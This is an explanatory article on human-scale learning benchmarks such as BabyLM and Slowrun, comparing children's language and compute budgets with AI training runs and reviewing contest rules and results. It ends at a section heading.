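# Human-scale learning benchmarks as early signs of a more compute-efficient kind of AI

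## What these tests measure and why they are watched

Human-scale learning benchmarks test how efficiently an AI system learns compared with people. Some limit training to roughly as much language or visual experience as a child gets while growing up. Others give a trained system an unfamiliar puzzle or game and measure how much money or how many moves it takes to succeed. Most AI benchmarks score only final performance, regardless of whether a model was trained on a large part of the internet or on a shelf of books.

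Researchers and policy analysts watch these tests because they might give an early sign of a far more efficient way of building AI. New learning methods tend to start small, so a test that runs on a modest budget could reveal one before any company had spent heavily on it. But scores on small tests also rise for other reasons, such as extra computation or help from a larger model. Distinguishing these gains from a new kind of learning requires some care over what each test measures.

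These tests matter for governance because several proposals for international agreements on AI assume that training a leading model takes very large computing clusters, which inspectors can find and monitor. In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that most of its models of that year had needed less computation than outsiders thought. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for such agreements, since clusters that nobody monitors might soon be big enough to train a leading model. A method that learned as efficiently as a child could make the problem much worse. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like method of roughly this kind to overtake today's methods.

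### Today's recipe, and what would count as a rival

Nearly all leading AI systems are built the same way. Developers start with a transformer, a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and interprets each token using the ones before it. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching Anthropic's models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

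*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a large open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for any given token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI then trained separate expert versions for mathematics, coding and other domains, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to match the experts' predictions. Small models need a lot of text too. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has only 2.8 billion active parameters, but its pretraining alone used 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code.

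Reinforcement learning adds a great deal of practice. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, but a common training algorithm has the model generate hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. The Chinese company Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which the model can act, to train and evaluate its Kimi K3 model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a blog's reading of the company's own account.

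A rival paradigm is a way of building AI that does not rely on pretraining large transformers on vast data. The usual example is brain-like learning, in which an algorithm modeled on how the brain learns would learn language, objects and skills from roughly one lifetime of experience. A new design alone does not qualify. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 93 attention layers, and in 69 of them Moonshot replaced standard attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, with a kind that takes less compute and carries forward a fixed-size summary. According to the blog, this and other changes made the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. But Moonshot still pretrained 2.8 trillion parameters and then used reinforcement learning, so K3 is an improved version of the current paradigm.

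A model trained on little text can still depend on vast data indirectly. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) mentions TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories on which very small models become surprisingly competent. A large language model wrote the stories, so any benefit the small models get from this well-chosen text comes partly from the enormous corpus used to train the larger model. Their competence is therefore not evidence that AI can do without such a corpus. By contrast, a plain transformer that reached general competence from a hundred million words would count as a rival, even with a familiar design, because it would not depend on vast data.

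### Four kinds of efficiency

People call AI systems "efficient" in at least four senses, and a system can be efficient in one sense but inefficient in another.

**Data efficiency** is how little training data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. BabyLM tests it for language by capping training at the number of words a child encounters. Studies that use video from infants' head cameras test it for vision.

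**Compute efficiency** is how little computation a system needs to reach that level. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, pretraining a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, with two used to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

Developers can to some extent trade computation for data. They can make several passes over the same text, or train a larger model on it, and the Slowrun benchmark fixes the data in order to find out how far this goes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that size alone does not go far. Its argument uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 and which gives a model's average prediction error, its loss, as

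L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that remains however large both become. When a developer divides a computing budget in the best way, the parameter term and the data term come out at similar sizes. An infinitely large model would bring the parameter term to zero. The data term could then grow to nearly twice its size before the loss got any worse, and with the fitted value of β, about 0.28, that corresponds to cutting the data by a factor of around ten. The essay concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether. The law describes ordinary training on fresh text, though, so it limits what a bigger model can do and leaves other uses of extra computation open.

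**The experience needed to learn a new task after training** is a separate measure. The essay's example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and Frank's is a child who learns the rules of a new board game at school. A trained language model can do something similar through in-context learning, where it picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The ARC-AGI-3 score reflects action efficiency, which is how few moves an agent needs, compared with people, to work out and complete an unfamiliar game. A system can learn new tasks quickly because its training used so much data. Frank observed in 2023 that in-context learning appeared to emerge only at very large scales of training data, and that models trained on human-like amounts showed none. A good score on new tasks is therefore weak evidence of how efficiently the system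 learned during training.

**Running cost** is the cost of each use of a trained model, and the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 leaderboards report it per puzzle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that this price falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and small models that imitate large ones both lower the price, but neither reduces the experience used to train the original model.

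DeepSeek-V4-Pro is efficient to run but needs far more training data than a person does. When processing a million tokens of text, it uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory that the company's previous model needed. But its training took 33 trillion tokens. Frank's upper estimate is that a well-read twenty-year-old has encountered about 400 million words, so the training text equals the total for about 60,000 such people.

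### What a person gets by the age of twelve

The number of words children hear is the best-measured part of their experience. Frank estimates that the speech around a child amounts to roughly a million words a month at most, and about 100,000 for children who hear little language. At those rates, the totals by age twelve are 144 million and 14 million words. The *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) also starts from the observation that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words. A hundred million words by age twelve is therefore a round number toward the high end of this range, and many children learn to talk well on far less.

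There is no comparable count of visual experience, so it has to be estimated from waking hours. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had about 53,000 waking hours by the age of twelve. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes about 2,000 words an hour and arrives at roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. At one token per word, that implies 100,000 waking hours, or about fifteen a day for eighteen years. Young children sleep too much to be awake that long, so twelve hours a day is a better estimate for them.

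The standard textbook figure for the brain's power use is 20 watts, which adds up to about 2,100 kilowatt-hours over twelve years. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, and at full load it uses that much energy in seven seconds.

The brain's computation is much harder to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusted most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Another starts with the computation artificial systems use to approximate the function of one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy budget and the physical limits on computation to set an upper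 bound. Estimates from the first method run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Carlsmith found that whole range plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there was under a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He warned that these are back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter.

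### A childhood against a training run

A twelve-year childhood lasts about 3.8 × 10⁸ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion) and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Instella-MoE.

More is known about the American companies' computation than about their data. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often much less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter on the same page points out that the largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*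 that the New York Times has since put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations.

| | Language in training | Multiple of a childhood | Computation in training (FLOP) | Multiple of a childhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood to age 12 | 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) | 1 | 4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Instella-MoE (pretraining) | 7.1 trillion tokens | 50,000 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
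| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (pretraining) | 33 trillion tokens | 250,000 | 10²⁵ | 25 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | no figure | | under 10²⁶ | under 260 |
| Grok 4 | no figure | | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no figure | | nearly 10²⁷ | 2,600 |

By these numbers, the data gap between the models and a child is far larger than the compute gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 250,000 times as much language as a child encounters and used about 25 times as much computation. Instella-MoE trained on 50,000 times as much language but used less computation than the child's brain. The brain uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each token of language the child encounters, while DeepSeek's training run used 3 × 10¹¹ per token, a ten-thousandth as much. Most of what the brain does in those twelve years is seeing, moving and keeping track of other people. Still, the comparison gives no reason to assume that a method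 that learned from as little data as a child would also need little computation. It might well need a great deal for each sentence.

The energy gap is wider than the compute gap because of the hardware. Epoch AI's figures for the largest data center in its data imply a power draw of about 1.6 kilowatts for computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. If such a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, around 40% of its peak, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 110 gigawatt-hours, or about 50,000 times the energy of the childhood. The larger amount of computation accounts for a factor of 260. The remaining factor of 200 comes from the greater energy efficiency of neurons, which a better learning algorithm on the same chips would not change.

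Both gaps are rough estimates. For words, the difference between talkative and quiet homes changes the ratio by a factor of ten, and if anything raises it, since the table uses a generous count for the child. Including the other senses lowers the ratio by much more. *The data black hole at the center of AI* suggests that all sensory experience up to adulthood might come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink DeepSeek's multiple to somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand. The low end of the token estimate is 28 tokens per waking second, and it depends on how finely a visual scene is divided, for which there is no settled method. The essay responds that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are as intelligent as anyone else. This counts against the idea that the volume of sensation explains human learning, though both groups still get plenty of experience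 through their other senses.

The compute gap is far less certain. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, a childhood takes about four times as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the model used less compute than the child. At 10¹³ FLOP per second, a childhood takes only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek's compute is then about 2,600 times that of a childhood, and GPT-6 Astra's is 260,000 times, as large as the data gap in the table. If the true requirement were near 10²¹ FLOP per second, no training run to date would come close to a childhood. Carlsmith's figures are also estimates of how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He notes that the most efficient way to do the brain's tasks need not resemble the brain's way, so the minimum could be lower than any of his methods suggest.

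The comparison leaves out what went into designing each learner. Epoch AI's "training compute" covers only the final run and excludes the earlier experiments, which can use more compute than the run itself. The figure for a childhood excludes evolution, which supplied the child's priors, meaning what a learner assumes about the world before any experience of it. Strictly speaking, efficiency also compares learners at the same level of performance, and a twelve-year-old and a language model never quite match. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has far more factual knowledge than any child. Frank adds that researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help, so some of the apparent gap may come from the tests.

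## Language models trained on a child's quantity of words (BabyLM)

BabyLM is a yearly contest in which teams train a language model from scratch on about as many words as a child hears while growing up. Researchers from several universities and companies started it in 2023 and have held four rounds. A small university team can afford to enter.

### The rules

The contest has two main tracks. Strict allows up to 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows up to 10 million. By Frank's estimates, even a child in a quiet home has heard more than 10 million words by the age of twelve.

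*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the ready-made corpus that the organizers offer. The largest part, 29 million words, comes from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with young children. Another 26 million words come from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English edition of Wikipedia, 8 million from British conversations and 1 million from American telephone calls. Teams may substitute any other text as long as the total stays under the cap.

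The first two rounds set no limit on how many times a model could go through its corpus. Since 2025, a Strict model may train on at most a billion words and a Strict-Small model on at most 100 million, counting repeats. This allows ten epochs on a full-sized corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the limit. Children do not hear the same sentences hundreds of times, and in 2024 the entries that used more computation tended to score higher, which favored well-funded teams.

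The organizers do not limit computation itself. They note that by some estimates a BabyLM entry is unlikely to use more of it than a child's brain does, and the arithmetic supports this. Their own 2025 model trained on 100 million words has about 120 million parameters and processes 1.6 billion tokens over ten epochs. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in less than an hour. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a child's brain would use about 320,000 times as much over twelve years. BabyLM therefore tests how well a model can learn from little data and very little computation. The rules would allow a method that used as much computation per sentence as the brain might, but training it on the same chip would take about thirty years.

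The organizers have run side tracks for paired images and text, for learning from a larger model's feedback (added in 2025), and for English, Dutch and Chinese together (added in 2026). In 2026 they also merged the image and feedback tracks into the main ones, so a Strict model may now learn from a teacher model. Any words the teacher writes count toward the student's limit, but the text that trained the teacher counts only if the student also copies the teacher's output probabilities.

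### The tests

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests grammar with 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so random guessing scores 50%.

EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) uses the same kind of comparison to test common sense. In a made-up example, the model reads that Ann handed the ball to Ben, and then has to give "Ben has the ball" a higher probability than "Ann has the ball".

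BabyLM uses seven reading tasks from two older collections, GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, as "Some children were outside" follows from "Three children were playing in the snow" (an invented example). Before each task, the model gets extra training, known as fine-tuning, on up to 10,000 labeled examples in addition to the 100 million words.

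In a test called entity tracking, the model reads about objects going in and out of numbered boxes, then picks the correct contents of a box from five options.

The human-likeness tests compare a model's behavior with people's. One involves the past tense of made-up verbs such as *veed*, which could become *veeded*, *ved* or *vode*. The score is the correlation between the model's probabilities for these forms and people's preferences. Another test checks whether people read more slowly at words the model rates as improbable. A third compares the order in which the model and children learn words.

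The organizers add hidden tasks shortly before each deadline to discourage teams from tailoring models to the tests. Global PIQA was one of these tasks in 2026, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). The mix of tests has changed from year to year, so overall scores from different rounds are not comparable. BLiMP has stayed in the mix, so it is the best guide to progress.

### 2023 and 2024: ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT

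Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won the first round with ELC-BERT (Every Layer Counts BERT). BERT is a transformer design from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words. Each layer of a standard transformer builds on the output of the layer before it, whereas each layer of ELC-BERT receives a mix of the outputs of all earlier layers, combined using learned weights. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, list ELC-BERT's BLiMP scores as 80% with 10 million words and 85% with 100 million.

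The same two researchers won in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which is still the contest's most influential entry. It trains one network on two exercises that normally belong to separate kinds of model:

1. In the GPT exercise, the network reads from left to right. At each position it has access only to the words so far, and it predicts the next one. After "the cat", it might have to predict "sat".
2. In the BERT exercise, the training program hides some of the tokens, and the network fills them in using the words on both sides. In the organizers' later version the program hides 30% of tokens at the start of training and 15% by the end.
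3. The two exercises normally produce their answers in different places. A GPT model outputs its guess for "sat" at the position of "cat", while a BERT model outputs it at the position of the hidden word itself. GPT-BERT moves the BERT answer one position to the left, so that the guess for "sat" always appears at "cat".
4. With the answers in the same place, the same weights can serve both exercises, and developers choose the mixture. The organizers later trained three versions, with about 94%, 50% and 6% of the GPT exercise.
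5. The finished model can work in either way. It can continue a text like GPT, or interpret a word using the context on both sides like BERT.

Training a language model to fill in hidden words helps when text is scarce, likely in part because the program can hide different words each time it reuses a sentence, which gives the model a new exercise. GPT-style training, in which the model predicts the next word, repeats the same exercise on every pass.

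Only a third of the training text for the winning entry, GPT-BERT, came from the BabyLM corpus. Another third came from FineWeb-Edu, which contains educational web pages, and the rest from Cosmopedia, which contains textbook-style passages written by a large language model. Like the small models trained on TinyStories, GPT-BERT thus got some indirect benefit from a vast corpus.

GPT-BERT scored 86% on BLiMP when trained on 100 million words. For 10 million words, Bazin and colleagues report 81% in their text but 71% in their table. The two figures probably come from different training runs, because the lower one is close to what GPT-BERT scored when the organizers retrained it under the ten-epoch limit.

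### 2025: the old winner stays ahead

For the third round, the organizers retrained GPT-BERT on their own corpus for ten epochs and used it as a baseline for teams to beat. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the version trained mostly on the GPT exercise scored 79.3% on BLiMP with 100 million words and 71.7% with 10 million. Those scores are 7 and about 9 points below the 2024 results. The paper also notes that the original models had exceeded the new limit on epochs. Their extra epochs and hand-picked text probably account for much of the difference, although the mix of exercises may also have played a part.

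Even this weaker GPT-BERT beat every new entry in the 100-million-word track. Charpentier and colleagues gave separate awards for language tasks and for human-likeness:

| System | Role | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 million words (Strict)** | | | |
| GPT-BERT, mostly BERT exercise | baseline | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly GPT exercise | baseline | 60.2 | 26.5 |
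| Simple-Diffusion | winner, language tasks | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2 | baseline | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| CLASS-IT | winner, human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| **10 million words (Strict-Small)** | | | |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | winner, language tasks | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly BERT exercise | baseline | 57.3 | 9.5 |
| MoEP | winner, human-likeness | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 | baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| **Learning from a teacher model (Interaction)** | | | |
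| BLM | winner, both awards | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| SimPO | baseline | 54.1 | 20.4 |

Published versions of the paper's abstract differ on the tracks where its models beat the baselines, but the scores are clear. Simple-Diffusion scored 4.6 points below the best GPT-BERT on language tasks. In Strict-Small, AMLM-Hard-Decay finished one point ahead.

Both winners on language tasks are variations on GPT-BERT. Simple-Diffusion varies how much of the text it hides, so the model learns to restore anything from a few missing words to nearly all of them. It also hides rare words more often than common ones. AMLM tracks which words the model predicts badly and hides those more often, so less of the training goes to words the model already predicts well.

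The Strict track received only seven models from four participants, so its weak results are little evidence of what a larger effort could have achieved. Strict-Small received fifteen models from nine participants.

The largest gain in data efficiency is over GPT-2, an ordinary left-to-right transformer from 2019. GPT-BERT scored 57.3 on language tasks after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 55.4 after training on 100 million. Changes to the design and training objective thus helped more than a tenfold increase in text. The organizers call their GPT-2 model naive, and a carefully tuned one would narrow the gap. Still, the contest exists to find improvements like this, and this one didn't require abandoning the transformer, since GPT-BERT is also one.

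Training in the teacher-feedback track was closer to how children learn, since parents respond to what a child says. In the organizers' baseline, a student model continues a passage from the corpus, and a teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, rewrites the continuation to make it grammatical and relevant. The student then trains on the corrected version and learns to favor it over its original. In the winning entry, BLM, the student completes a story, the teacher grades it for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning makes high-graded completions more likely. BLM scored 54.4 on language tasks, a point lower than the ordinary GPT-2 model, which trained on the same quantity of text without a teacher.

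### 2026: looped networks and rewritten text

BabyLM held its fourth round with EMNLP, a language-processing conference in Budapest, in late October 2026. The scores below come from entrants' papers and dated snapshots of the public leaderboard, so they show standings during the contest, not the official winners.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, about 1.5 points above the retrained GPT-BERT and 5 points below the original. In the Strict-Small track, an entry from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) ranked eighth of 127 on BLiMP with 72.3%, less than a point above GPT-BERT's score a year earlier.

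| Year | System | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT, no limit on epochs | 80% | 85% |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT, no limit on epochs | 81% | 86% |
| 2025 | GPT-BERT (mostly GPT exercise), ten epochs | 72% | 79% |
| 2025 | Winners on language tasks, ten epochs | 71% | 77% |
| 2025 | GPT-2, ten epochs | 66% | 75% |
| 2026 | Leaderboard during the contest, ten epochs | at least 72% | 81% |

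Several teams tried looped (or recursive) networks, which send the text through the same layers several times to add computation without adding parameters. So far, the evidence that looping saves parameters is clearer than the evidence that it saves data. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, two such models trained on 100 million words beat the GPT-style GPT-BERT on every test the paper reports. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a Strict-Small model with 12 million parameters that scored 71.2% on BLiMP, half a point less than a GPT-BERT with 31 million, but its overall score of 35.4 was below GPT-2's 37.4. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) includes small tuning runs in which a looped model scored 2 to 3 points less than an ordinary network with 48 separate layers.

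Qwenfant (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the new multilingual track when it was submitted, scoring 52.4 against 45.9 for the official baseline. Edman and Fraser, who had built AMLM the year before, used a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to cut the English training passages down to essentials and translate the result into Dutch and Chinese. They then trained Qwenfant on the three versions side by side.

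Edman and Fraser measured the effect of each step on the public tasks, where the total gain over the official baseline was 11.3 points. Their plain model accounted for 0.6 points. Joining short fragments of text into longer blocks, which needs no language model, fixed a weakness in how the corpus was laid out and added 6.3 points, more than half of the gain. The summaries and translations, which came from a model trained on trillions of tokens, added 2.7, and a larger network that reads single characters added the remaining 1.7.

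None of these entries suggests a new kind of AI. They are all transformers, and the best grammar scores have barely changed since 2023, apart from the drop when the organizers limited repetition of the training data.

### What did not help

Some of the ideas drawn most directly from child development have done worst. One is curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy text before harder text. It was again the most popular approach in 2025. Teams have ordered text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical nesting, but Bazin and colleagues conclude that none of these orderings helped consistently. Orders that depend on the model's progress work better. AMLM, for example, keeps changing which words it hides as the model improves.

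Training on speech addressed to children has also had mixed results. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from CHILDES or from Wikipedia. The scores were also equal on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children, so unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain the result. AMLM-Hard-Decay, which won the 10-million-word track, was trained on text that contained no child-directed speech. On a harder grammar test, though, GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words scored 65% with a mostly spoken corpus and 49% with Wikipedia.

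Images have not helped either. Nobody beat the organizers' image-and-text baselines in 2024. The only entry in 2025, BitMar, scored 49.0 on language tasks, against 55.8 for the better baseline. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms an earlier finding that models trained on images and text tend to do worse than text-only models on tests of language alone. The organizers supplied images as outputs from a fixed vision network, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held entrants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for what a child sees while someone is talking, which head-camera studies capture more directly.

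Extra computation had no clear effect in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues plotted each model's average score against its training FLOP and found a positive correlation only in the teacher-feedback track, whereas in 2024 the correlation had held across the contest. The new ten-epoch limit probably explains much of the change, because extra passes over the text are the simplest way to turn computation into a higher score. A modest trend would also be hard to detect with so few models in each track. The result shows that the choice of method matters a great deal at this scale, but not that computation is useless when text is scarce. Slowrun tests that question more directly because it does not limit computation.

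### How close the models are to people

The people who judged BLiMP sentences for comparison agreed with the expected answer about 89% of the time individually, and 96% when researchers combined their judgments. The combined figure is a better estimate of what people know about their language, because part of any one person's error comes from lapses of attention, which largely cancel out in a group. GPT-BERT, the best BabyLM model, scored 86%. That is 3 points below the individual figure, but the model made more than three times as many errors as the combined judgments did.

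Bazin and colleagues say it is fair to compare the models with adults because studies suggest that children process syntax much as adults do by age five. They estimate that a child has heard about 50 million words by then, half the Strict track's limit.

More text closes the gap only slowly. MiniBERTa, a small BERT-style model trained on Wikipedia, books and other articles, scored 59% on BLiMP with one million words, 73% with 10 million and 80% with 100 million. The first tenfold increase in text added 14 percentage points, and the second added 7.

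BLiMP scores also don't reliably distinguish small models from very large ones. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries scored about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. A small model can therefore learn much of the grammar that BLiMP covers from very little text, but a high score is not evidence that it matches a large model in other respects.

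BabyLM models fall much further short on the other tests, which shows that they learn a good deal of grammar but very little about the world that the sentences describe. On EWoK, where guessing scores 50%, the retrained GPT-BERT got 49.5% with 10 million words and 52.3% with 100 million. The highest EWoK score on the 2026 Strict leaderboard was 59.5% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* came out. In entity tracking, where guessing among five options scores 20%, the 2026 Strict-Small GPT-2 model got 19.1%. On GLUE, the models score below both Llama and people, even with fine-tuning.

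### Harder syntax

BLiMP tests some parts of grammar only lightly. Linguists have long argued over the "poverty of the stimulus", the idea that children arrive at complex rules despite hearing few or no examples of them. Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. If a model without such constraints learned the same rules from a child's input, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

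Questions are the classic example. English turns "The boy who can swim is tired" into "Is the boy who can swim tired?" by moving the main clause's verb to the front. A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "Can the boy who swim is tired?" In a 2023 experiment that Bazin and colleagues describe, Yedetore and colleagues trained two networks on about 10 million words of CHILDES and tested which rule they had learned. The transformer followed the correct rule in 26% of cases, and the LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, did so in 15%.

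PoSH-Bench (Yang et al., 2026) addresses this debate with 4,500 sentence pairs covering yes/no questions, pronouns, limits on where question words can move, and the contraction "wanna", which English allows only in some places. GPT-2 models trained on a mostly spoken corpus scored 65% overall with 10 million words and 69% with 50 million. On yes/no questions they scored barely above chance, regardless of the amount or type of text.

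Bazin and colleagues take these results as a sign that accuracy drops on harder syntax. The overall scores support this only weakly, so the evidence comes mostly from the questions. GPT-2 scores 65% on PoSH-Bench, almost the same as the 66% it scores on BLiMP after training on 10 million words from a different corpus. Their PoSH-Bench scores also come only from GPT-2, which scores well below GPT-BERT on BLiMP. A stronger BabyLM model might do better.

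One test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, did include a winning entry, ELC-BERT. The test first trains a model on examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule concerns grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in *-ing*, and the other concerns a surface feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a". New examples then show which rule the model has adopted. Scores range from −1, if the model always follows the surface rule, to 1, if it always follows the grammatical one. ELC-BERT scored −0.01 when trained on 10 million words and 0.10 when trained on 100 million. Most other entries in 2023 scored below zero, and the organizers later dropped the test.

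Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not yet shown that a learner without built-in grammar can master syntax from a child's input, although this does not prove it impossible.

### How childlike the training is

Even a BabyLM model that matched people would have learned under different conditions from a child. Ten epochs of 100 million words expose it to a billion words, about seven times what children in the most talkative homes hear by age twelve. In the first two rounds, the organizers defended unlimited repetition by arguing that people can go back over what they heard in memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers offered no evidence for this and that it assumes a lot about how children learn.

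Researchers also disagree about what a childlike corpus contains. Bazin and colleagues classify 58% of the second BabyLM corpus as transcribed speech, but the figure would be about 38% without film subtitles. The text used to train the 2024 version of GPT-BERT was about 19% speech, while Yang and colleagues used 75%. CHILDES also includes what the children themselves said, which is not part of what they learn from. Adults also read to children, often in richer sentences than they use in speech, and nobody has established how much written language a realistic corpus should include.

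All these corpora are text, already divided into consistently spelled words, whereas children have to find the words in the sounds they hear. A few researchers train models on audio instead. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes a network trained on audio from a thousand days of infants' surroundings and reports that its vocabulary grew at a pace similar to children's.

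### No in-context learning, and the contest's other aim

In-context learning may be the most important ability that BabyLM models lack, since much of the general usefulness of large language models depends on it. For the 2025 round, the organizers wanted to replace fine-tuning on GLUE with prompting, which would have taken less compute. They kept the fine-tuning because they found that models trained on so little data do not develop robust in-context learning.

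Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the retrained GPT-BERT may have processed too little text to develop induction heads, which in-context learning relies on. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern in the text and copy what came next. Earlier research found that they develop only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the retrained GPT-BERT processes 1.6 billion, counting repeats. In the call for the 2026 round, Choshen and colleagues still describe in-context learning at this scale as an open problem and encourage entrants to work on it. A BabyLM model that could reliably learn from its prompt would be much stronger evidence of a new kind of learning than a few more points on BLiMP.

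The BabyLM website presents small-scale training as a way to develop techniques that might later work at larger scales and to build more plausible models of how people acquire language. A model's failures are also useful for studying how people acquire language. Researchers can control everything a model reads and examine it at each stage of training, which they cannot do with a child.

The 2025 checkpoints' scores on the past-tense test don't change over the first 10 to 50 million words, then begin to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that this rise may reflect a shift from memorizing forms or overusing a rule to real generalization. In another 2025 study, Askari and colleagues tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient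 Language Modeling* reports a small but significant negative correlation between when children learn words and when the official GPT-2 model in the 2026 Strict track learns them, so the model tends to learn earlier the words that children learn later.

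## More computation on a fixed 100 million tokens (Slowrun)

Unlike BabyLM, NanoGPT Slowrun doesn't limit how many times a model may go through its text. In this contest, which the AI lab Q Labs opened in February 2026, every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, about 77 million words, and the lowest validation loss wins. The unlimited track allows up to 64 H100 chips for a week, according to the rules in Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Shorter tracks allow one eight-chip machine for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours. Q Labs chose 100 million tokens because that is small enough for people to try radically different learning algorithms.

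Losses in this contest range from about 3.4 down to 3.0. A loss of 3.4 means that the average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among 30 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.0 reduces that to 20.

### What "10x data efficiency" means

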